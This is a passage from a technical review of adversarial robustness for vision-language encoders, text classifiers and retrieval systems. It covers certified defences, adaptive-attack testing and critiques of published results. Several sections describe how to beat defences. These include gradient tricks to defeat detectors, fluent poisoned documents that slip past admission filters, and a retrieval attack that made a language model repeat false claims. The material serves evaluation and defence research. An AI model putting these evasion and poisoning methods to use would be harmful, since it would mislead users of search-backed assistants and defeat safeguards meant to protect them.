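Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't train against word swaps, which often change the meaning. They also trained the image and text encoders separately and didn't test an attacker who alters the picture and caption together, as the strongest attacks on image-text matching do.

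### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argue that requiring FARE's encoder to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, which is the method's main convenience, leaves the encoder little room to become robust. They instead used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on huge collections of images and captions from the web, and trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with those encoders. The table shows caption scores on COCO, and the last column gives the scores under the stronger of Malik and colleagues' two white-box attacks.

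| Image encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 77.3 | 53.5 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| Adversarially trained on web images and captions, same size as CLIP | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, larger | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

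The encoders trained on web data are far more robust than FARE and lose little accuracy on clean pictures. On the OK-VQA questions, the encoder of CLIP's size kept 26.6% accuracy under the stronger attack, compared with 8.1% for FARE and 0% for ordinary CLIP. Its clean accuracy was 53.8%, against CLIP's 56.3%.

These results are strong evidence for large-scale adversarial training, but weaker evidence that staying close to CLIP limits FARE, because the two approaches also differ greatly in how much data they used for adversarial training. The encoder trained only on ImageNet didn't have to stay close to CLIP's embeddings either, and it did worse than FARE in every column. A direct test would train two encoders on the same web data, with and without that constraint.

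Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on LLaVA, with altered pictures as input. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack fell to zero. With the robust encoder, training raised the caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean inputs, the caption score fell by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Training worked best with the encoder frozen. When it also updated the encoder, the caption score under attack was 35.1 instead of 43.5.

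### Calibrating encoders for several media

Retraining an encoder such as UniBind for every medium would take a lot of computation. Liao and colleagues instead leave the encoder unchanged and add a small network after it for each medium. This network first learns to reproduce the encoder's embeddings of clean inputs, then trains on adversarial examples to correct the embeddings of altered inputs. Of the three training losses they tried, the researchers judged cross-entropy, which pulls each altered input towards its correct class, to be the best compromise. Before this calibration, UniBind's accuracy at 8/255 was 12.5% on video and at most 1.5% on the other inputs in the table.

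| Input | Clean, before | Clean, after | 2/255, after | 4/255, after | 8/255, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 63.8% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% | 51.1% | 48.5% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 74.5% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% | 31.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Sound | 70.6% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |

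These numbers can't all measure robustness, because the calibrated model recognises thermal images more accurately after an attack than before, and most accurately at the largest budget. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so accuracy under a properly run attack can't be higher than clean accuracy, and a larger budget can't make the attack weaker.

The most likely explanation is that the attack targeted the original encoder, not the calibrated model. Liao and colleagues made their training examples in advance, so the added network could learn to recognise the marks this attack leaves, which are clearer when the changes are larger. Attacking the complete model would show how much robustness remains. On photographs, calibration barely helped even in this easier test, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 19 points.

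### Interval bounds over permitted synonyms

Testing a model against attacks can show only that the attacks tried so far failed. Certified robustness is a proof that every attack within the budget must fail. For text, the budget is usually a list of permitted substitutes for each word, and the attacker may change every word at once. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studied film reviews, where the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to test.

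One certification method uses interval bounds. For each word, it finds the smallest and largest values in each embedding entry across all permitted substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the substitutes' embeddings. The method then computes the range of each layer's possible outputs from the ranges of its inputs. If the entire range of the final score is on the correct side of the decision threshold, no permitted combination of substitutes can change the label.

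In an invented example, each word's embedding is two numbers. The classifier subtracts the second number from the first for each word, adds up the results, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. The text is "great film", and the attacker may replace "great" with "good" and "film" with "movie".

| Word | Embedding | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 |
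| good | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| film | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 |
| movie | (0.3, 0.25) | 0.05 |

For "great" and "good", the first number lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4, so the lowest possible contribution is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. For "film" and "movie", the lowest is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The total can't fall below 0.05, so the method certifies the text as positive.

Suppose the list also allows "fine", at (0.7, 0.6), in place of "great". The second number can then reach 0.6, so the lower bound for that position drops to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and the lower bound for the total drops to −0.15. The method can no longer certify the text, although all six combinations still score above zero. The bound is too low because it allows for a word at (0.5, 0.6), a corner of the box where no permitted word lies. With a classifier this simple, one could skip the boxes and find the worst substitute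 for each word directly, but that doesn't work in a deeper network, where the words interact.

Jia and colleagues trained their models to keep the bounds tight by minimising a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst possible loss. They started with small boxes and enlarged them during training. Against permitted substitutions, the resulting models were 75% accurate on IMDB film reviews, compared with 35% after training on random substitutions and 8% after ordinary training. On the shorter SNLI sentence pairs, their models were again 75% accurate, compared with 71% after training on random substitutions and 41% after ordinary training. Random substitutions therefore worked nearly as well on short texts, but gave no proof of robustness.

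*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied similar bounds to both character swaps and synonym substitutions. Neither approach extends easily to large models, because the bounds loosen a little at every layer and the looseness compounds. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds were too loose to use on BERT.

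### Randomised smoothing

The method in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) doesn't require access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a list of up to 100 related words, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. An attacker who swaps in a synonym changes the replacement list for that position, but if the old and new lists mostly overlap, the random copies will look much the same.

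For each word, let r be the smallest share of its replacement list that it has in common with any of its synonyms. Multiply the r values for all the words together and call the result R. No combination of synonyms can change the share of copies that get a particular label by more than q = 1 − R. The label is therefore safe if

(share for the top label) − (share for the runner-up) > 2q

Suppose the model classifies 80% of the copies as positive and 20% as negative, a lead of 0.6. If three words have an overlap of 0.95 and the rest overlap completely, R is 0.86 and 2q is about 0.29, which is less than the lead, so the label is safe. With ten such words, 2q is about 0.80, which is more than the lead, so the method can't certify the text.

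A long review would fail this test if most of its words had replacement lists that only partly overlapped with those of their synonyms. Ye and colleagues avoid this by grouping words connected by chains of synonyms. All the words in a group of up to 100 share one replacement list, so swapping one for another does not affect the vote.

Longer lists make more groups overlap completely, but they also put less closely related words into the random copies. The effect on a small neural network shows the trade-off on IMDB reviews:

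| Maximum words per list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's answer is correct and provably stays correct under every permitted change. SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on IMDB, but only 20.1% accurate when TextFooler altered the inputs. On Amazon reviews, a harder task, SAFER certified 24.92% with the small network, while interval bounds certified 12% to 14%.

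### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how fast a model's output can change. If Mⱼ is the steepest that the output can rise or fall as input number j changes, then changing each input by δⱼ moves the output by at most

Σⱼ Mⱼ |δⱼ|

If the bounds on the output's sensitivity to two inputs are 0.2 and 0.5, changing those inputs by 0.3 and 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.11 (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1), so a score of 0.4 can't fall below zero. Training adds the sum of all the bounds to the loss, which pushes the model to react less to every input.

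Training with growth bounds worked well against actual attacks. On IMDB, an ordinary recurrent network was 89.1% accurate on clean reviews and at most 1.6% accurate under three word-swapping attacks. With growth bounds, accuracy was 89.6% on clean reviews and between 76.8% and 84.3% under the attacks. A network trained with interval bounds reached 77.6% on clean reviews and about 68% under attack, and took more than eleven times as long to train.

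The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds, but its tables don't support this and contain no certified accuracies. The 84.3% is the recurrent network's accuracy under a single attack, and the network with interval bounds scored 67.6% under the same attack. Another attack reduced the accuracy of the network that scored 84.3% to 76.8%, so a certificate covering both attacks couldn't exceed 76.8%. For recurrent networks, the researchers also computed the bound for only the last step in each reading direction, although an attacker can change words anywhere in the text. The method is better described as a promising form of robust training than as a certificate.

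### What each certificate covers

| Method | What it proves | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | No combination of listed substitutes changes the label | The list in Jia and colleagues' tests has up to eight neighbours per word, filtered by a language model |
| SAFER | No combination of synonyms from its table changes the majority vote | The proof is statistical, with a chosen risk of error such as 1%, and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the classifier |
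| Growth bounds | The output of the bounded layers moves by no more than a calculated amount | The number of words stays fixed, and someone must still show that this amount is too small to change the label |

A certificate for synonym substitutions doesn't cover typing errors, inserted or deleted words, changes in word order, or synonyms missing from its list. A certificate for "A gripping film with a clever script" might cover "A riveting movie with a smart script", but it wouldn't cover "The script is clever and the film grips you", which a reader would consider just as close in meaning.

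In a comparison by Bouri and Saoud, SAFER's accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.5% on clean reviews to 9.5% under the TextFooler attack, although SAFER's own paper reported a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Both results can be correct, because TextFooler could use its own, looser list of substitutes, and the certificate covers only words in SAFER's table.

A certificate can also cover substitutions that change a text's meaning. If the list of allowed substitutions includes "sappy" for "romantic", as in some attacks, a certified classifier has to give both versions of a review the same label, even where a reader would not. And for a new text whose correct label is unknown, the certificate proves only that the allowed substitutions won't change the classifier's label, which may still be wrong.

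Certified scores are comparable only when the methods use the same lists of allowed word substitutions. The 2022 causal-intervention method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews. That was 7.2 points more than the next-best method in its own tests, but 11 points less than SAFER's published figure.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

For image encoders, more adversarial training data has clearly reduced the loss of performance on clean images. With FARE at 4/255, LLaVA lost about 13 points of its clean caption score in Malik and colleagues' tests. With an encoder of the same size, trained adversarially on web data, it lost one point and was much harder to attack. Size can't explain that gain, since the larger version added only 2.4 points on clean images and 4.1 under the stronger attack. That attack still cut the larger version's score by more than half, so the trade-off has narrowed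 mostly through better performance on clean images.

Larger models did no better in the LEAF tests. When both encoders were robust, accuracy at classifying news by topic with one character changed was 63.2% for the smallest of three models, and 53.3% and 46.3% for the two larger ones. The models also differed in their original training, so this doesn't show that size caused the lower accuracy.

Better training objectives have also recovered some of the accuracy lost on unaltered images. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight ways of retraining an image encoder. On unaltered images, TeCoA has the lowest accuracy on almost every dataset, and the paper's own method has the highest on most. Training models to be less confident can also reduce the loss of accuracy, at least on small image collections.

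For text classifiers, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends more on the method than on the amount of data. HotFlip's adversarial training did not lower accuracy on clean news stories. Growth bounds did not lower the recurrent network's clean accuracy on IMDB, but lowered it from 74.7% to 73.0% on Yahoo questions. Neither method gives a usable proof of robustness. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, interval bounds lowered clean accuracy on IMDB by 8 to 12 points. SAFER's certified accuracy with BERT was about 4 points below ordinary BERT's clean accuracy, but in the causal-intervention paper's tests, SAFER's clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. The paper attributes this to the chains of synonyms, which connect many unrelated words.

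Text models become harder to certify as they grow. Interval bounds already fail on BERT, which is far smaller than the language models that now classify text. SAFER needs only a model's outputs, so a developer could apply it to a model of any size, but each answer would require running the model many times.

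## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts to it

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to beat. Testing without adaptive attacks shows only that the defence stops attacks designed without it in mind. For example, JPEG compression protected ImageBind well against ordinary adversarial illusions but poorly against illusions designed to survive compression.

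### The procedure

A tester can apply the same six steps to almost any defence:

1. State what the attacker knows and how much they may change. If the developer claims white-box robustness, the attacker has the weights, the defence's code and its thresholds, and lacks only the random numbers it draws while running.
2. Attack the whole system together, including any step that cleans the input and any detector that can reject it.
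3. Replace steps that block gradients with ones that let them through.
4. Try several objectives and search methods, including some that only query the system. Use enough steps and restarts that adding more no longer helps.
5. Raise the budget until the defence must fail.
6. Score each input by the worst result from any attack.

Rounding is a simple example of a step that blocks gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and so does one at 0.44, so the computed gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real defence forwards but treat the rounding as if it did nothing when computing the gradient backwards. If that gradient shows that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker moves the pixel to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe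 this method, known as BPDA, as well as one for defences that use random numbers. There the attacker averages the gradient over many runs:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( f(x, rᵢ), y )

where rᵢ is the set of random numbers drawn in run i. The resulting change works on most runs instead of just one.

Raising the attacker's budget tests whether the attack works. If every pixel can move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. If a classifier with ten equally common labels is still 40% accurate at that budget, the attack has failed to find changes that certainly exist. The equivalent test for a text classifier is to let the attacker replace every word.

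The last step needs a record of which inputs each attack broke. Suppose a model labels 100 inputs correctly, one attack breaks 30 of them, another breaks 25, and 10 of those inputs are broken by both. Together the attacks break 30 + 25 − 10 = 45 inputs, so the worst-case success rate is 45%. From the separate rates alone, a reader could tell only that the combined rate was between 30% and 55%. The gap between the separate and combined rates can be large in practice, as it was when Stutz and colleagues combined many attack runs on one of their models. The combined rate describes an attacker who can try every attack and see which works, so it overstates the risk from someone who gets a single attempt.

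### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The loss may be flat almost everywhere, as with rounding, or so jagged that the gradient at one point does not help predict the loss a short distance away. A gradient attack then fails, so the model looks robust.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
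|---|---|
| Random changes or query-only attacks beat a gradient attack | The gradient attacker has more information and should do at least as well |
| A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate | Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed |
| Some inputs survive an enormous budget | A successful change must exist, so the search missed it |
| The loss jumps up and down during the attack | The gradient isn't pointing in a useful direction |
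| More steps or restarts keep breaking more inputs | The search stopped too early |

A badly tuned attack can also produce any of these signs, but either way the test overestimates the model's robustness. Liao and colleagues' results for UniBind showed one of these signs, with accuracy on several kinds of input rising as the budget grew.

Developers sometimes respond to suspected gradient masking by generating adversarial examples on a separate copy of the model and showing that they don't transfer to the defended one. This is weak evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim that a model is 50% accurate under attack.

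### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020 nearly every newly published defence came with some kind of adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues checked whether those tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences, most of them for image classifiers, from three leading machine-learning conferences, and they reported every result. Their attacks beat all thirteen, and most of the defended models were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence.

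One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps the largest values in each layer of a network, the top tenth in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the network's output jumps. Its developers reported that a network with this defence and adversarial training was 50.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 photographs when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. They had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, but not with attacks that work by querying the defended network.

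Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss near ordinary images and found that it stayed roughly constant over a very short distance, jumped, and stayed constant again. The surface was like a staircase, nearly flat at most points, so the overall slope is visible only when you compare points further apart.

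Their final attack did this by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, spread about as widely as the budget allowed. After 100 such steps, or about two million evaluations per image, accuracy fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse, because the attack used during training couldn't find good adversarial examples either.

Another of the thirteen defences shows why the attack's objective matters. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores change too much. Its developers reported catching 71.4% of attacks, and their tests included an attack that averaged its gradient over the noise. But that attack aimed to maximise the loss, which produces unusually confident wrong answers that the detector can recognise. The detector can also catch attacks that look for the smallest successful change, because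 they stop so close to the border between labels that noise flips the answer.

Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the attacked image until its raw scores matched:

minimise ‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

where z gives the raw scores, x′ is the altered image and x_t is the ordinary one. The altered image then had a normal level of confidence. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the researchers also averaged over the noise, it caught none. The same approach should work against many confidence thresholds and detectors, since it aims for scores that the system accepts from real inputs.

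These attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack built for someone else's defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so running a standard collection of attacks is a useful start but doesn't replace studying each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks also defeated twelve recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

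### Filters on search collections

A search system can filter out strange passages before anyone runs a search. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested two such filters against the GASLITE attack, making each filter as strict as possible without removing any genuine passage.

One filter removed passages to which the language model GPT-2 assigned very low probability. It worked well against the basic attack because the tokens that attack adds are mostly nonsense. The researchers then tried three adaptations: adding a penalty for unlikely text to the attack's objective, cutting the added text from 100 tokens to 10, and choosing each token only from those GPT-2 rated most likely. All three adapted attacks kept most of their success after filtering. The filter has to let through even the least likely genuine passage in the collection, so an adversarial passage also gets through if it is at least as likely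 as that one.

The other filter removed passages with unusually long embeddings, which give crafted passages their advantage on some dot-product models, and it also stopped the basic attack. When GASLITE added a penalty for embedding length, its passages got past the filter and reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries, compared with about 0% for simpler attacks. Ben-Tov and Sharif count this as bypassing the defence and expect a better balance between length and similarity to make the attack more successful. But without the filter, a single passage had reached the top ten for every unseen query about a concept on the same model, Contriever-ms, so on this evidence the filter still cut the attack's success rate by about nine-tenths.

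### Ten ordinary passages for one query

To keep out hubs, a system can check each new document against a set of typical queries and refuse it if it would appear in the results for too many of them. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, attacked this kind of check with ten documents that each ranked high for the target query and for few others. In a collection of 100,000 documents, the ten took an average of 9.96 of the top ten places, and the check admitted nearly all of them.

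The researchers also wrote the documents as ordinary text, with the query's words followed by a false claim. These documents took all ten places and passed the check. A small language model that answered from the search results then repeated the false claim for 88% of the target queries. A fluency filter caught none of the documents, because they were as predictable to GPT-2 as genuine text.

A system can also check new documents as a group. Pathak and Sharma added a check for batches of near-identical documents, which caught every tightly grouped attack and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine batches. They then adapted the attack by spreading its embeddings further apart. Each embedding still had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 to the query, above the 0.68 needed for tenth place, but the documents were no longer near-identical. A further check, for documents that rank high for the same queries,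 reduced the number of top-ten places the attack took from ten to an average of 4.5.

The researchers report the 88% result only for the check on single documents, not for these stronger checks. Ten texts that share a query's wording and a claim are probably close to the near-identical batch that the group check catches. The spread-out attack put embeddings directly in the collection. A version in real text used strings of loose tokens, which a fluency filter catches every time. An attacker would need documents that are fluent, spread out and close to the query, and the study doesn't show that anyone can write them.

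Pathak and Sharma go further and argue that no admission check can contain this attack. They prove that

(share of attacks caught) − (share of genuine batches flagged) ≤ D

where D measures how different the two kinds of batch are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. This holds for any check that sees only the new documents' embeddings and the typical queries. But it rules out a good check only if D is small, and that depends on what genuine uploads look like.

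In the researchers' tests, a trained classifier perfectly distinguished attacks from real batches of documents, even batches on niche subjects. But it did no better than chance at distinguishing attacks from batches that the researchers had moved to the same part of the embedding space. On a stream that included these batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends mainly on whether real users upload such batches, which the experiments don't show.

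The proposed alternative is to check for demand once people start searching. A new set of documents about a popular subject will appear in the results for many different queries, while an attacker's documents appear for only one. A detector based on this difference caught all the attacks on 300 target queries, with 1% false alarms. But as in the original tests of the admission checks, none of the attacks was designed to beat the defence. Pathak and Sharma list four ways an attacker might try: targeting popular queries, spreading the documents over several queries, adding them slowly, or submitting fake searches to create demand. The detector has not yet been tested against these methods.

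### Robust CLIP encoders

In *Semantic Ensembles Fool CLIP*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, Promptfoo describes an attack that uses many text descriptions at once and states that it gets past robust encoders such as TeCoA and FARE. The entry cites experiments from *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), but that paper uses the attack to train a new encoder, SAFT, and none of its tables shows the attack succeeding against TeCoA or FARE.

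The idea came from a weakness in ordinary attacks on CLIP. The researchers altered pictures of six kinds of animal to make them less similar to one caption, such as "a photo of a platypus". Every picture became less similar to that caption, but only 64.8% became less similar to fuller descriptions written by a language model. When the measure also compared parts of each picture with the descriptions, the figure was 28.6%. Their attack therefore minimises the average similarity to M descriptions of the correct class:

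(1/M) Σₘ cos( E(x + δ), tₘ )

where E is the image encoder and tₘ is the embedding of description m. As with a passage aimed at many search queries, this is the same as working with the mean of the text embeddings.

This attack should help when the attacker doesn't know which captions a system uses. If they do know, it may be weaker than a direct attack, because CLIP's answer depends on the gap between the right caption and the best wrong one. The database entry also lists FARE among defences trained on a single caption template, but FARE's training uses no captions. A test of the entry's claim would need to run both kinds of attack on TeCoA and FARE with the same budget and captions.

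The paper does test how well SAFT resists ordinary attacks. The table shows average accuracy on 15 datasets not used for retraining, with an attack budget of 1/255. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR are two other ways of retraining CLIP's image encoder. The SAFT results are for the version whose descriptions came from a text-only language model.

| Encoder | Tiny-ImageNet training, clean | Tiny-ImageNet training, attacked | ImageNet training, clean | ImageNet training, attacked |
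|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 53.6% | 31.3% |
| FARE | 58.7% | 17.9% | 58.3% | 30.9% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4% | 27.5% | 55.0% | 32.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 62.4% | 29.0% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% | 63.1% | 30.8% |

SAFT was the most robust method when trained on Tiny-ImageNet, but when trained on ImageNet its remaining advantage was accuracy on clean images. Its lead over TGA-ZSR in the Tiny-ImageNet tests also shrank under a stronger attack, from 3.9 points under projected gradient descent to 1.2 points under AutoAttack. When the perturbation budget rose to 4/255, SAFT's accuracy fell to 8.7% and TeCoA's to 2.3%, so training at 1/255 gave little protection against larger changes.

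Zhang and colleagues also report that a larger SAFT model beat FARE by 10 points under attack. On three of the datasets in that comparison, SAFT's accuracy under attack is identical to its clean accuracy to two decimal places. A copying error is a more likely explanation than a failed attack, because the 15 printed figures average 55.7%, while the paper gives their average as 53.5%.

Malik and colleagues provide better evidence that robust encoders need harder tests. Switching from a weaker attack on LLaVA to a stronger one removed well over half of the remaining caption score with the FARE encoder, but only about a third with the encoder trained on web data. Much of the second encoder's robustness was therefore real.

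Other defences correct each incoming image without changing CLIP's weights. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adds noise meant to cancel an attacker's changes, and reports an average gain of 52.41 percentage points in accuracy under attack at 1/255. The attacker in that test had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the added noise. *ATAC* (2025) reports that at 4/255, attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it removed most of the robustness of both ATAC and TTC, an earlier method of this kind, although ATAC kept significantly more. FPT-Noise needs to be tested against adaptive attacks before its gain can count as robustness.

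### Cleaning inputs with generative models

A generative model can clean an input by rebuilding it to be more typical of the model's training data. DiffPure, the best-known example for images, adds noise to a picture and then restores it with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise.

Computing a gradient through all of DiffPure's steps takes a lot of memory, which made the defence hard to test. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026), a survey, describes an attack that needs less memory because it works backwards through the steps one segment at a time. The attack lowered accuracy under attack by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. The survey calls the defence broken, but those drops show only that earlier tests overstated its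 robustness, and it may still give some protection.

The same survey found that no published attack had worked backwards through any of four similar defences for text and multimodal models. Three protect text classifiers. The first masks some words and has a language model fill them in, MaskPure repeats this with random masks, and DiffuseDef removes noise from the classifier's internal representation of the text. The fourth, CoDefend, cleans images before a vision-language model processes them.

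The published results still have some value. A query attack such as TextFooler takes the cleaning into account if it reads its scores from the complete system. Random masking makes those scores noisy, so the attacker should average several runs. The shortlist-and-test search adapts similarly. If a spelling corrector changes "mooP" back to "mood", the attacker includes the corrector in the exact test and keeps only edits that still fool the classifier. The obvious next test for DiffuseDef and CoDefend is a gradient attack through the cleaning step.

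Akbarian and colleagues let the attacker run the attack through their defence for ImageBind. The defence rebuilds each picture with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Without the defence, attacks generally reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the target text in fewer than 1,000 steps. With it, none reached 0.8 in 3,000 steps, and most stayed below 0.19. That is well short of the average similarity of 0.52 that attacks had needed to succeed in an ordinary pipeline.

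However, the researchers partly attribute the result to the autoencoder disrupting the flow of gradients, which is how masking works. They don't report a query-only attack, a larger budget, or an attack that skips the autoencoder when computing the gradient. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the attacker in their setting can't optimise through the cleaning model at all. The defence has passed one adaptive test, but that test doesn't show whether it is robust or only masks gradients.

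### The case for imperfect defences

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack, because real attackers have limited money and patience, and many have no access to the model's weights. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the evidence for the thirteen defences was too weak, not that the techniques behind them are worthless.

The most common argument for an imperfect defence is that it raises the attacker's costs. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs a dollar, and a defence that cuts the success rate to 1% raises that to ten dollars. A spammer who earns 50 cents from each delivered message was already losing money and now loses more, while a fraudster who expects to gain $1,000 is barely affected. There is some evidence that defences make attacks take more time or computation. Adaptive attacks took much longer against ATAC than against TTC,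 and the attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million evaluations per image.

But an attack takes less work per use if the attacker can reuse the result. GASLITE's Harry Potter passages worked in a chat program they weren't made for, and one trigger phrase can fool a classifier on thousands of texts. Defending also takes extra computation on every input. The ten-source version of the noise detector that Tramèr and colleagues beat needed thousands of noisy evaluations to classify one image.

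How well a query limit works depends heavily on the attack. In Guo and colleagues' tests on BERT, a limit of 50 queries stopped most of TextFooler's attacks on short film reviews but few of the label-only attacks. A limit also does nothing against examples prepared on a surrogate, or against passages prepared through another account with the same embedding provider. It helps most when the attacker has to make repeated attempts on the system itself. One of the thirteen defences used so much randomness that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5%, someone who submitted the same image 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, so limiting repeats would reduce the risk.

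Layers of defence can also help, though less than they would if their errors were independent. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would then together miss only 1%, but an attacker who optimises against both makes their errors coincide. In Pathak and Sharma's tests, the layered admission checks still cut the attack from ten places to 4.5, which could leave enough genuine documents for a reader to notice a disagreement. Adding a layer can also weaken a defence, as k-Winners-Take-All did to adversarial training. A tester should compare the combination with its best single part under the same adaptive attack.

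A proven guarantee holds even against an attacker who adapts, provided the attack stays within the limits the proof assumes. The tester therefore has to ask whether a real attacker would stay within them. Some certified search systems, for example, answer from each retrieved passage separately and combine the answers, with a guarantee that holds as long as only a minority of the passages are malicious. If the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker supplies all ten, the guarantee no longer applies.
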